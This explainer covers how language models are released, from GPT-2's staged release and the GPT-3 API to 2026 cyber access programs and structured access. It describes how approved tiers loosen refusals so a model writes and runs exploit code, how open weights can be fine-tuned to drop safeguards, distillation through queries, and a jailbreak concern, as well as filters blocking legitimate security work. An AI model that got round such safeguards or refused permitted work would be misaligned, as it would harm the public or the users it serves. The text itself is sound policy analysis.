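# Serving a language model through applications, metered calls, usage records and revocable access

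## Background: publishing a model or serving it

A language model is a computer program that continues text. A company or university that has trained one can publish it, so that anyone can download and run a copy, or keep it on its own servers and answer requests over the internet. A developer that serves its model can make people apply before they use it, cap how much they use it, keep a record of each request, and shut out those who break the rules. OpenAI and Anthropic both run access programs of this kind in 2026. Since 2019, developers and researchers have argued over how much misuse such controls prevent, and how much useful work they prevent too.

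### How a model produces text

The main thing a developer publishes or withholds is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. GPT-2, the model that started the argument, has 1.5 billion of them. According to OpenAI's announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), GPT-2 was trained on 40 gigabytes of internet text with the single objective of predicting the next word from the words before it.

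A language model predicts tokens, which are pieces of text, often shorter than a word. Suppose a user types "The library opens at". Software splits this prompt into tokens and runs the model's computation on them once, which is called a forward pass. The result is a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. These might be 0.40 for "nine", 0.25 for "ten", 0.05 for "noon", and very small values for thousands of others. The software then picks either the most likely token or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, and adds it to the text. If it picks "nine", the text becomes "The library opens at nine", and another forward pass gives probabilities for the next token. This repeats until the software picks a token that marks the end or the reply reaches a length limit.

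If x₁, …, xₜ are the tokens so far, one forward pass computes P(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ). A reply of 200 tokens therefore takes about 200 passes.

These steps are the same on any computer, but how much of them the developer can see depends on who owns it. A user with a copy of the weights can run the passes on private hardware, alter the weights by further training, and never contact the developer again. With an application programming interface (API), the user's program instead sends the prompt to servers the developer controls, which run the passes and return the finished text. Because the weights stay on those servers and every prompt goes through them, the developer can count, store and refuse calls.

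### GPT-2 and the staged release

*The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Toby Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis, draws on 42 interviews from 2019 to 2021 and describes how AI researchers expected one another to post their software online promptly when they published a paper about it. The reasons are scientific. Code, like a biologist's lab notebook, lets others repeat the experiment, and no description of a model with billions of parameters is as good as the model itself. But the software that researchers need to check a result is also a working tool that anyone can download.

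OpenAI broke with the custom on 14 February 2019. It announced GPT-2, which it said could write coherent paragraphs on almost any subject, but withheld the weights, training code and dataset. It released only a much smaller version and its sampling code. OpenAI was worried about uses such as misleading news articles, impersonation, spam and phishing, and automated abuse on social media. It called the decision an experiment and admitted that it was not sure it was right. It knew that other groups had the skill to rebuild the model, but hoped to keep their number small at first and gain time for a discussion.

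In May, OpenAI named its plan "staged release", meaning the gradual publication of a family of models, with pauses in which people can study the effects of each. By then it had released versions with 124 million and 355 million parameters (it first gave the figures as 117 million and 345 million). A version with 774 million followed in August and the full model in November. OpenAI also shared the larger models privately with selected partners. Its August update named four: Cornell University, the University of Oregon, the University of Texas at Austin and a terrorism research center at the Middlebury Institute. MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI concluded that both staged release and sharing models with partners were worth repeating.

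The pauses produced evidence, some of it worrying. In one group surveyed by the Cornell researchers, 72% judged articles written with GPT-2 credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, though a person had selected some of the better GPT-2 articles. OpenAI said that such results made it more cautious about releasing language models. The Middlebury team fine-tuned GPT-2 (trained it further on new examples) and produced models that wrote propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, but the company thought a detector in real use would need to be right at least 99.9% of the time.

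OpenAI released the full model anyway, partly because the last increase in size seemed to add little. On a ten-point credibility scale, people gave the full model 6.91 and the 774-million-parameter version 6.72. OpenAI also said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". This was weak evidence of safety, because OpenAI couldn't see how people used downloaded copies and could learn of misuse only if those responsible talked about it or someone else caught them. The company conceded that it could not be aware of every threat.

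It is also unclear how much time the staged release gained. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but none had published a full-size copy, and several developers of similar models had chosen to hold back their own largest versions. The delay lasted for some months because others cooperated.

Critics meanwhile objected to the decision on several grounds. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), a post from the teaching and research group fast.ai, observed that OpenAI was worried about abuse at scale but had not said what scale it meant. The digital-rights group EFF objected to the phrase "responsible disclosure", which OpenAI had borrowed from computer security. Security researchers who practise it keep a flaw secret until someone has patched it and then publish, while OpenAI had set no date for publishing anything.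 Even The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, which supported OpenAI, accepted language researchers' main complaint that GPT-2 was similar in design to earlier published models and improved on them largely through more data and computing power. If that is right, withholding the weights stopped only people who could not afford to train such a model themselves, though they may have been most of the people OpenAI was worried about.

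Some suspected a publicity stunt (Fortune, 2025). The dispute resumed six years later, after OpenAI published an account of its safety work suggesting that the fears about GPT-2 had been overblown. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy lead and a co-author of the 2019 announcement, accused the company of rewriting its history.

### A third option: *Release Strategies and Language Models*

Staged release slows publication, but each stage is still irreversible. A short blog post by Pamela Fine Mishkin, *Release Strategies and Language Models*, describes two alternatives. One is to release everything at once, which serves open science. The other is what the post calls an API release, in which outsiders may use the model but never receive it.

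The post is undated, and the year in its web address, 2030, cannot be right. It most likely dates from spring 2020. It mentions the full release of GPT-2 in November 2019 and describes as recent a paper by Madaio and colleagues, *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (2020), which Microsoft's research site lists under 19 March 2020. It doesn't mention the API that OpenAI launched that June, which would have been the obvious example, though this omission doesn't prove that the post came earlier. Mishkin's home page, also undated, gives OpenAI as the author's current employer and mentions earlier work with the British government department responsible for digital policy. It is unclear whether Mishkin had already joined OpenAI when writing the post, which refers to the company as "they".

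Mishkin explains the idea with two analogies. The first is a medieval manuscript in a temperature-controlled library. Anyone can look at images of it online and read scholarship about it, but only people with proven expertise may handle the original. They have to apply first, and they may pass through a metal detector on the way in and out. The second is restricted census data, which researchers can reach only through particular machines. Before they publish, reviewers check that nobody could use the results to identify a person in the data.

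The analogies fit different parts of the proposal. A library guards its manuscript because there is only one copy and handling wears it out, whereas the danger with weights is that they are so easy to copy. The metal detector is therefore the part of that analogy that applies. Census data is closer, because it is also a file that anyone could copy, and the risk lies in what people do with it. But the census office reviews results before they leave the building, while Mishkin's scheme only keeps a record of use that the provider can check afterwards.

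The proposal is three sentences long. Outsiders would get "a restricted number of calls to the forward pass" through a competitive application, and could lose access for breaking the terms and conditions. The provider would record when and how people used the model.

Mishkin writes that "tokens" would be "meted out" to successful applicants. These tokens appear to be permits, since applicants win them in a competition and a provider can revoke them. The word is confusing because a token in work on language models is a piece of text, and the sentence could just about be read as describing a quota of text. "Allowance" is a safer name for what the applicant receives, which is a limited number of calls or the credit to pay for them. The phrase "calls to the forward pass" is also slightly imprecise. A single API request usually sets off many forward passes, one for each token of the reply, so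 an allowance of a thousand passes might produce only a handful of paragraphs, while an allowance of a thousand requests might produce far more.

Mishkin claimed that with a record of use, "we could retain full control over potential misuse". That is a lot to claim for a log, which only shows the provider what someone asked and what the model replied. Someone must still read it and recognize the misuse, and by then the reply has been sent. The provider can refuse the next call because it holds the weights. The post concedes that the scheme "interferes with an open-source science utopia" and limits who can examine the model. Its comparison of strategies also lists two drawbacks of holding a model back, namely lost beneficial uses and the energy others use to train their own copies.

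Mishkin also did not think that safety should depend entirely on how a model is released. Mishkin warned in the post that by the time a model is ready for release, it may be too late to make it safe, and the pressure to release it may be too strong for a proper debate. This is why Mishkin was interested in Madaio's paper, which offers developers a checklist, modeled on surgeons' checklists, to work through while they are still building a system.

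### The GPT-3 API

On 11 June 2020 OpenAI put a version of the third option into practice, on a scale nobody had tried with a language model this powerful. It offered GPT-3, the much more capable successor to GPT-2, only through an API that took in text and returned text (OpenAI, 2020). The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) reported that the service would start as a free, two-month private beta.

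OpenAI gave three reasons for not publishing the weights. First, selling access would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. Second, the models were so large and expensive to run that few organizations apart from big companies could have used the weights. Third, an API made it easier to respond to misuse, because the company could start with a few users and widen access over time, whereas it could not adjust access to a published model that turned out to have harmful applications. Only the third reason concerns misuse. The first would apply equally to a harmless model, and the second weakens as computing gets cheaper. When OpenAI (2024) explained the choice again, in a comment to a US government agency, it quoted the first and third reasons but not the second.

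*OpenAI API* (2020), a copy of the announcement as it read at the end of July, says that OpenAI had vetted each beta user individually and would cut off uses such as harassment, spam and astroturfing (fake grassroots campaigns). Under the version revised in September, OpenAI limited access to approved customers and uses, and developers had to pass a "production review" before opening a GPT-3 application to the public. Reviewers asked how risky and how open-ended the application was, who its end users were, and how the developer planned to deal with misuse. An application that lets anyone generate large amounts of text from any prompt is easy to abuse, so OpenAI favored constraints such as having a person check the output or limiting its length and topic. It would also terminate access for applications with too few safeguards against abuse by their own users.

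In Mishkin's sketch, the provider judges applicants, as a library judges scholars. OpenAI also judged products, and relied on the customer to police the people who used them. OpenAI's announcement set no fixed number of calls per customer. It listed "active monitoring" among the constraints that could make an application safer, but did not describe what records OpenAI would keep.

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Irene Solaiman, 2023) sorted models by how their makers first released them, on a six-level scale from fully closed to fully open. It placed GPT-2 under staged release and GPT-3 under API access. After GPT-2, restricted release became more common, especially for the most powerful models from large companies. Smaller groups founded on a commitment to openness, such as EleutherAI, continued to publish their models.

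OpenAI also had a separate program for academics, the part of its arrangement most like the manuscript library, that let outside researchers study GPT-3 and how people might misuse it. By September 2020 the program had tens of thousands of applicants. OpenAI was starting with what it called "a very limited number of researchers", and gave priority to proposals on fairness and representation.

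## How applications, allowances, records and revocation work

*Release Strategies and Language Models* left most of the practical questions open, including what applicants must prove, how the provider counts their calls, and what people can do if it revokes their access by mistake. OpenAI and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, have since had to answer these questions in four programs. Both companies revise their terms often, and the terms in force in early December 2026 differ considerably from the summer's.

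OpenAI's Researcher Access Program gives academics API credit. The other three programs are for cybersecurity. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, now called Daybreak, and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program let approved people use the companies' models for security work the models otherwise refuse. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organizations a model it had decided not to release publicly.

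Cybersecurity suits such programs because a model that can find a flaw in software can help the owner fix it or an attacker exploit it. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the company's generally available models therefore block most cyber work. This also hinders people who test and repair computer systems for a living, and an application can help the provider tell them apart from attackers.

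### Application and approval

Applicants first verify their identity. Anthropic asks individuals for an original government photo ID and may ask for a live selfie. Organizations also give their legal name, address and registration number, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page for applicants.

Both companies ask about the applicant's work as well as their identity, because an identity check doesn't show what they intend to do. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. OpenAI considers identity, risk, intended use and whether the applicant can strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. It says a commercial contract does not guarantee approval.

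By default, Anthropic approves only internal use, which mostly means security work on an organization's own code, products and infrastructure. A security firm that wants to use Claude for its clients needs a further approval for each service it offers. Anthropic accepts applications from firms whose own staff operate the model and hand over finished work. It also accepts applications for defensive products whose customers cannot direct the model or see its raw output, but not yet for products that let customers write prompts.

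Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains the reason for this distinction. A malicious user with direct access can try to steer the model toward harmful work, but a tool that returns only a suggested repair or a security alert gives that user much less to misuse. OpenAI used similar reasoning for its production reviews in 2020. It is stricter about Daybreak, which customers may not build into anything they offer to outsiders. OpenAI directs companies that want to do so to a separate partner program.

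Approval makes the provider's filters less strict. Both companies filter requests with classifiers, which are programs that sort requests by how dangerous they appear. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example in which a user asks for working attack code for a known flaw in React Server Components, which is software for building websites. GPT-5.5 with its ordinary safeguards refuses and offers safer help, such as a scanner that looks for vulnerable versions. For a user with Trusted Access, the same model writes the attack code and a vulnerable server to try it on.

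The user then asks the model to test the attack against a live address. GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access declines, while GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI reserved for a smaller group, carries out the attack and breaks into a test service. OpenAI said it had trained this version mainly to be more permissive and did not expect it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5, so at least in this case, the higher level of access mostly led to fewer refusals.

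At every level of its program, Anthropic prohibits extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data. Approval for security work does not loosen its safeguards on biology.

### Credentials

Once the provider has approved someone, it has to recognize that person's calls. The usual method is an API key, a long secret string that the user's program sends with every request. The servers use the key to look up which account to charge and which permissions apply. But anyone who obtains the key can use it, and the provider cannot distinguish a thief from the owner by the key alone.

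Anthropic limits the damage by making keys expire. In Defense Access, the lowest tier of its program, Anthropic accepts only keys that last seven days or less, and from 15 December 2026 it will accept no keys. It recommends that the customer's own infrastructure verify the identity of each program, which then receives a short-lived credential. Administrators in the two higher tiers are already required to turn keys off, although Anthropic still asks those customers on the application form to confirm that they replace their keys every seven days.

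Since 1 October, OpenAI has required individuals to sign in with at least one physical security key, a small device holding a secret that nobody can copy to another machine. For its newest restricted model, GPT-6 Cyber, it also checks that an organization's API requests come from internet addresses on an approved list.

An approved organization usually has to take another step before its access changes. According to *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console*, Anthropic issues a grant to the organization, and an administrator then assigns it to a workspace, a section of the account with its own members. Calls from other workspaces keep the ordinary safeguards. In Daybreak, the user's program must also select the looser safeguards in each API request to most of the newer models. A company can therefore use the looser safeguards for its security team and keep the ordinary ones for, say,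 a customer-service chatbot on the same account.

### Metering and the size of an allowance

Providers bill by the token instead of by the call because each token of a reply takes a forward pass. They charge separately for input (the prompt) and output (the reply). Output costs more, partly because the model can process a whole prompt in a single pass, though a longer prompt needs more computation. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives a starting price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens.

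If every exchange has the same length, the number that an allowance buys is

exchanges = allowance / (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

where the prices are per token. Suppose the allowance is $1,000, and each exchange has 1,000 tokens of input and 500 of output. At Mythos 5.2 prices the input costs $0.008 and the output $0.02, or $0.028 together. The allowance buys about 35,700 exchanges, which take nearly 18 million forward passes to generate.

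Conversations use up an allowance faster than separate requests. The model needs the earlier text to follow a conversation, so each new request normally includes everything said so far, and the customer pays for it again as input. If a user adds 1,000 tokens in each of ten exchanges and the model replies with 500 each time, the conversation uses 77,500 input tokens and 5,000 output tokens. It costs $0.82 before any discount for repeated text, while ten separate exchanges would cost $0.28. The same $1,000 buys about 12,200 exchanges in such conversations.

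Prices also change. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) set the price of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, at $25 and $125 per million tokens. At those prices, $1,000 buys about 11,400 of the separate exchanges, less than a third as many as with Mythos 5.2. If an allowance is meant to limit misuse, a fixed dollar amount becomes less effective as prices fall, because it buys more use. A token limit would avoid this problem, but it would still allow more harm if the model were more capable.

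Providers also set rate limits, which restrict how fast a customer can make calls. These are separate from the allowance, so a researcher can have credit left and still have to wait. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* tells researchers in this position to request a higher limit. Those on the free tier must first register a payment card, even though their credits will cover the bill.

### Records and review

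A provider can bill for a call knowing only which account made it, when, and how many tokens it used, but it also needs the prompt and the reply to look for misuse. People disagree about whether providers should keep prompts and replies, since they may contain a customer's secrets. Some business customers have an arrangement called zero data retention, under which the provider does not store them after processing.

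By default, Anthropic keeps prompts and replies from its Mythos models for 30 days for safety monitoring. It also requires participants in the Cyber Verification Program to accept data retention, but organizations that already have an exemption for its Mythos or Fable models can keep zero data retention for internal work. (Fable is the public counterpart of Mythos, with stronger safeguards.) This exception is recent. In July, according to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, API customers with zero data retention had to set up a separate workspace where Anthropic stored their data.

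Anthropic is also preparing a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. The customer would store prompts and replies in its own infrastructure, and Anthropic would run automated safety monitoring on them there. Approval for OpenAI's Daybreak does not change whether a customer has zero data retention, but customers with zero data retention must set up Private Safety Processing before they can use GPT-6 Cyber.

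A large provider has too many records for people to read, so software flags suspicious ones. Anthropic requires by default that people can review these flags. Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers Claude models, doesn't yet support this review, so for now Anthropic limits the program on Bedrock to organizations with an exemption from data retention.

Some checks run before the user gets a reply. OpenAI says that its systems may block a request, slow it down or pass it to a different model, and that the model may also decline to help. These checks make mistakes, and both companies warn approved users that the checks may still block legitimate work. A flag is therefore a reason for someone to look at the record, but it is weak evidence of bad intent by itself.

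### Losing access and getting it back

A provider can refuse a single request, withdraw a special permission or close the whole account. Anthropic says it may "review, narrow, or withdraw" access to its program at any time, in its sole discretion, if it sees activity that violates its policies. It also treats serving customers without approval as grounds for removal. People who lose a special permission can often keep using the ordinary product. For example, someone who loses Daybreak keeps their ChatGPT account and existing chats.

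People can also lose access for reasons other than misuse. OpenAI may withdraw an individual's approval because the person turned off a security setting or no longer has a qualifying plan. Even after fixing the problem, the person must apply again, and OpenAI may refuse. At Anthropic, if an organization has more users than its tier allows, all its workspaces lose the special access until the number comes down.

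In one case, OpenAI found a technical problem in its own verification process, removed access from the affected individual accounts and apologized. It told the account holders to apply again under its current rules but did not guarantee that they would get access back.

Appeals are the least developed part of the scheme. Researchers who think OpenAI has warned or suspended them in error can appeal through its help center. In Daybreak, however, support staff cannot overturn a verification decision or give details of the checks behind it. Anthropic had a form for reports and appeals in July, and admitted that it expected to reject some eligible applicants by mistake. Under its December terms, rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

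Reapplying helps people who have found better evidence more than it helps those whose evidence was already good but was misjudged by a reviewer. None of these terms provides for an appeal to anyone outside the company that made the decision.

### OpenAI's Researcher Access Program

This program looks the most like the proposal at first sight, because researchers apply for a limited allowance. OpenAI gives successful applicants up to $1,000 in API credits, which expire after 12 months. Applicants must belong to a university, another research organization or a nonprofit that does research, and must be in a country where OpenAI offers its API. OpenAI is especially interested in researchers with little money or institutional support.

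OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program application* requires a research question and a description of how the applicant will use the company's products. Reviewers judge whether the proposal fits the program's priorities and whether the applicant and institution are genuine. They review applications only in March, June, September and December, and the credits take another four to six weeks to arrive. A researcher who applies in early April might have to wait until August to start.

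Researchers who change universities cannot take their credits with them. Those whose credits run out or expire must apply again. Researchers must still follow OpenAI's usage policies, even though OpenAI lists the potential for misuse among the topics it wants them to study.

The allowance is enough for many projects. The University of Nevada, Las Vegas, advises staff that a pilot project using OpenAI's API typically needs $50 to $100, an active semester-long project $250 to $500, and a heavy or grant-funded one $1,000 or more. The maximum allowance may not always have been $1,000. In *Researcher Access Program API Grant Expired in 6 month?*, a post on OpenAI's forum, powenlo1991 reported receiving $5,000 in July 2024, though this is only one user's account.

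The main difference from Mishkin's proposal is that the credits work only with OpenAI's publicly available models. A researcher whom OpenAI turns down can still open an ordinary account and pay to use the same models. OpenAI uses the application only to decide who gets a subsidy, so it can do little to prevent misuse.

OpenAI's newer and much larger offer to academics is also a subsidy. Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) reported in July that the company would give 100,000 researchers free access to its advanced models through 2027, and that each could invite four collaborators. The grant is a ChatGPT subscription, not API credit, so researchers have usage limits instead of a sum to spend. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, grants approved after 16 November come with Plus seats.

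### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

In July this program had one tier and covered only Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models. On 6 October Anthropic divided it into three tiers and added Mythos, its most capable line of models for cybersecurity. Two of the tiers are for offensive work, in which people attack a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses. A planned attack of this kind is called a penetration test, and a group that specializes in them is called a red team.

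| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Responding to incidents, analyzing malware, confirming flaws | Penetration tests, writing attack code | Attacking critical systems with permission, such as power grids or transfers between banks |
| Who can apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
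| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Anthropic requires more evidence as the risk increases. For Defense Access, applicants verify their identity, describe their work and accept the terms, and organizations confirm some basic security measures. A company's own red team applying for the second tier must prove that the company has an established security program, for example with a recognized certificate or a bug bounty (a standing offer to pay for reported flaws) that has run for at least a year. The team must also confirm that someone with authority over the target approves each test in advance, and show its skill through professional certificates, published work or a redacted report.

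A specialist testing firm may need only one piece of evidence, such as an industry accreditation or public credit for finding a recent flaw. Smaller firms without such evidence can qualify if they have been in business for at least a year, employ two certified testers, publish information about their services and can document recent work. This route matters because a scheme based only on reputation would shut out newcomers.

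Organizations in both higher tiers must also confirm that they run background checks and control the devices their staff use. Applicants for Specialized Access must explain what they cannot do with Red Team Access, and Anthropic reviews each of their applications with the US government. Much of this evidence is the applicant's own statements. Anthropic can look up a certificate in a public directory, but it is harder to check from outside whether a company's devices are secure or whether a client really agreed to a test.

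Approval in this program does not include an allowance of calls. Anthropic limits the number of users in the higher tiers but sets no special quota on their calls. Customers pay for their use or draw on their existing plans, so a member with enough money can make as many calls as any other customer. OpenAI's research program, by contrast, grants an allowance for models that need no special permission.

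### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI launched this program early in 2026 and in April added levels for people who had passed stricter checks. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted it with Anthropic's approach at the time, which limited Mythos Preview to about 40 organizations. OpenAI was trying to make its tools widely available to defenders while keeping attackers out.

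By May, OpenAI offered three levels: GPT-5.5 with ordinary safeguards, GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access, and GPT-5.5-Cyber. In August, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*, it introduced the present tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Blue covers defensive work such as analyzing malware and checking repairs, and adults can apply for it as individuals. Red is for businesses that carry out authorized attacks and more advanced research, and individuals cannot apply.

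What a customer can do depends on both its tier and the model. Blue customers get relaxed safeguards on GPT-6 Sol, but they need Red to get them on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. Even Red customers need separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber, the restricted model that OpenAI announced on 5 November in *GPT‑6 Cyber*. This lets OpenAI reconsider whom it trusts each time it has a more capable model, but customers may find the rules hard to follow.

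At first this program, like Anthropic's, granted permission but no subsidy. On 3 September, OpenAI committed $1 billion to people who defend essential services. OpenAI's *Daybreak* page describes this as $1 billion in credits, for which defenders can apply. But the announcement, *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, describes a package of training, technical support and partnerships as well as subsidized access, so the credits may total less than $1 billion.

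### Anthropic's Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic decided that Mythos Preview was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to release generally. The model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including a 27-year-old one in the operating system OpenBSD. Anthropic gave access to 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic wanted to let them repair their systems before attackers had an equally capable model.

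Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. If split evenly among about 50 organizations, the full amount would give each $2 million, which is 2,000 times the largest grant in OpenAI's research program. At the Preview prices, $2 million would buy about 23 million exchanges of the length used earlier.

In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new organizations in more than 15 countries, each of which had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. By then, the first partners had found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws. This is good evidence that access through an interface can be useful on a large scale, but it does not show how well the controls prevented misuse, and people did use Mythos without authorization.

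Of the four programs, Glasswing at its launch came closest to Mishkin's proposal. People outside the program could not buy the model, Anthropic chose the members, and the members received an allowance. In the research program and the Cyber Verification Program, the allowance and the restricted access are separate.

Glasswing still differed from the proposal in two ways. Mishkin imagined a competition that any researcher could enter, whereas Anthropic selected organizations whose software many other people rely on, though it invited open-source maintainers to apply through another of its programs. The credits also subsidized members' use without capping it, since Anthropic planned to let them pay for more once the credits ended. OpenAI's credits for defenders, which came five months later, are closer to the proposal in that people apply for them.

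Glasswing is now merging into the larger Cyber Verification Program. On 6 October Anthropic said that existing members would move to the Specialized Access tier of that program, whose published terms do not include credits.

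## The case for keeping the model behind the interface

All four of these programs depend on the company keeping the weights and letting others use the model remotely. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) named this arrangement and made the fullest case for it. Under structured access, the developer controls how users interact with an AI system to prevent them from doing harm with it, on purpose or by accident, and from escaping the restrictions by altering the system or building their own version.

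### A file that is also a tool

A model's weights are information, stored in a file that anyone who has it can inspect, copy and send to someone else. A suitable computer can also use the file to do practical work, such as writing the conclusion of an essay or sorting social media posts by their politics. The debate over GPT-2 was mostly about which pieces of information OpenAI should publish. Shevlane's main point is that a developer can instead let people use the model without giving them the file. The developer can then limit what they do with the model and revoke their access, much as a building's owner can limit which rooms a keycard opens and cancel the card.

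Some biology laboratories already work like this. They print DNA to order, so customers can get DNA without needing the machine. The laboratories have to screen the orders because a customer could use the DNA for research or for a weapon.

Using a language model can't be fully separated from getting information about it, because every reply shows a little of how the model behaves. Someone who collects enough replies can train another model on them, which is called distillation. A provider can slow this by limiting how many queries each user may send, so these limits protect the model itself as well as restricting what people do with it.

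### Why publishing part of a model does not work

Shevlane argues that software can't be shared selectively the way facts often can. A hospital can tell an insurer the date of an operation without handing over the patient's whole record, but software is "how to" information, and the same know-how serves many purposes, good and bad. There is "no sweet spot" at which users know enough to do only good things with it, because anyone who knows enough to run it can run it for any purpose.

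Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers trained on 147 million exchanges from Reddit. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (*DialoGPT*, 2019) published the model but withheld the code that picks the tokens, because the output was occasionally toxic. Users needed this code to turn the model's probabilities into sentences, but they could easily find a substitute that gave them the whole chatbot. Microsoft's project page mentions several substitutes, including one that is ten lines long.

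The researchers also ran an invitation-only demonstration of a chatbot with controls on toxic output. They could enforce those controls on a system they hosted, but not on the file they had published.

DialoGPT is a fairly easy example because the missing piece was simple to replace. A developer could withhold something harder to rebuild, but that would also stop more people with good intentions. OpenAI's decision to publish the smaller versions of GPT-2 first had a similar problem, since they wrote less convincing fake news but were also worse at everything else.

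Shevlane argues that even if a developer publishes a model that never learned a dangerous skill, anyone with a copy can train it further until it learns that skill. Researchers have tried to prevent this. One method, MimosaNet, adds weights that don't affect the model's performance until someone changes them, at which point performance changes dramatically. Another encrypts the weights so that the model works well only for users with a secret key. Shevlane considers such protection "an uphill struggle" on a computer that the user controls.

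The argument against partial publication therefore depends on how easily someone can restore a missing skill. If it takes a few hours of fine-tuning, Shevlane is right. If it takes nearly as much data and computing power as training a new model, a developer could publish a model that is useful for most purposes but not much help for the dangerous one. The difficulty may well vary from skill to skill.

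Even if a developer published the right amount of information, it could not take it back later or stop recipients from passing it on. The inability to take it back is an example of the Collingridge dilemma, the theory that by the time people can see a technology's effects on society, they can no longer reverse them. Shevlane's *Sharing Powerful AI Models* presents structured access as a way to counter this, because a developer that discovers serious harm can withdraw the model or restrict how people use it.

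When OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it warned that determined attackers could fine-tune them to comply with harmful requests, and that it would then be unable to add safeguards or revoke access. OpenAI evidently thinks the benefits of releasing a particular model can outweigh the drawback that the release is irreversible.

### Two kinds of control

Shevlane divides the developer's methods into two groups. Use controls govern who may use a system, for what, and how. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering the system or building their own version to escape the use controls.

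A developer can restrict how people use its language model by changing the model or by controlling who gets access. Suppose it does not want people to use the model for medical diagnosis. It could remove medical text from the training data, but that would also make the model less useful to medical students. Or it could ask applicants what they want the model for and turn away those who want diagnoses. Google has combined the two approaches in its Vision service, where facial recognition works only on certain celebrities and Google limits which customers can use it.

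Controls on modifying and reproducing a model include withholding the weights and training code, defending the servers against theft, and limiting queries to hinder distillation. Controls on use depend on these measures, because a model's refusals offer little protection if a user can train them away, and rejecting an applicant achieves little if they can download the same model from someone else.

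A developer can attempt both kinds of control on software that runs on the customer's own machine, for example by selling a license key that expires after a year. Some software has to run locally, such as in a self-driving car, which can't rely on a constant internet connection. But the developer has no direct way to see what the customer does with local software. If the software runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can require people to log in, give different users different permissions, set quotas, monitor use, and change the rules when they turn out to be wrong.

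Under its early rules for GPT-3, OpenAI treated some uses as generally safe (such as extracting keywords from a passage), banned others (such as spam), and judged the rest case by case. It did not want customers to build chatbots that would discuss anything, but a chatbot that answered only mathematics questions was probably acceptable. A customer could build one by placing each question in a template with a few worked examples, including one in which the chatbot politely declines to answer a question about the 1996 US presidential election. Because every finished prompt went through OpenAI's servers, OpenAI could in theory notice if the customer later removed the restriction.

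Both chatbots would run on the same weights, so OpenAI could allow one and ban the other only by controlling how people used GPT-3, not by deciding how much of the model to publish.

The same skill can help or harm, and serving a model through an interface does not remove that difficulty. The company has to decide what to allow for every customer and often for every request, rather than once for everyone, as it would if it published the weights. It has much more information to base those decisions on, including the customer's identity, stated purpose and earlier prompts, but it can still allow harmful uses or refuse legitimate ones.

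Shevlane would also let approved researchers study and modify models through the interface. Shevlane answers the complaint that structured access centralizes power by saying that governments or independent bodies could set the rules.

### A withdrawal in June 2026

On 12 June 2026, at 5:21 pm Eastern Time, Anthropic received an order from the US government to suspend all access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by foreign nationals, including those it employed. It had just opened Fable 5 to the public, according to the South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced the same day that it was disabling both models for every customer to be sure of complying.

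The company described Fable 5 as a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Nobody could recall a file from that many computers.

The withdrawal was also selective and reversible. Constantin (2026) reported a week later in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* that some early testers, including Cisco and the security company Dragos, still had the preview version, while the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had lost access. The government had authorized limited access to Mythos 5 again by 27 June, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *US Authorizes Limited Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026).

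This is strong evidence that a provider can withdraw a model, a part of Shevlane's argument that critics of GPT-3's closed release could once have called theoretical. It is much weaker evidence that withdrawing a model prevents harm. Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting around the model's safeguards. The company said the demonstration it had reviewed found only a few minor software flaws, which were already known and which other public models could also find. If so, the withdrawal took a tool away from a very large number of people for some days and did very little to hinder attackers. However, Anthropic was objecting to the order, so it is hardly a neutral judge.

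### Applying for a copy: OPT-175B and LLaMA

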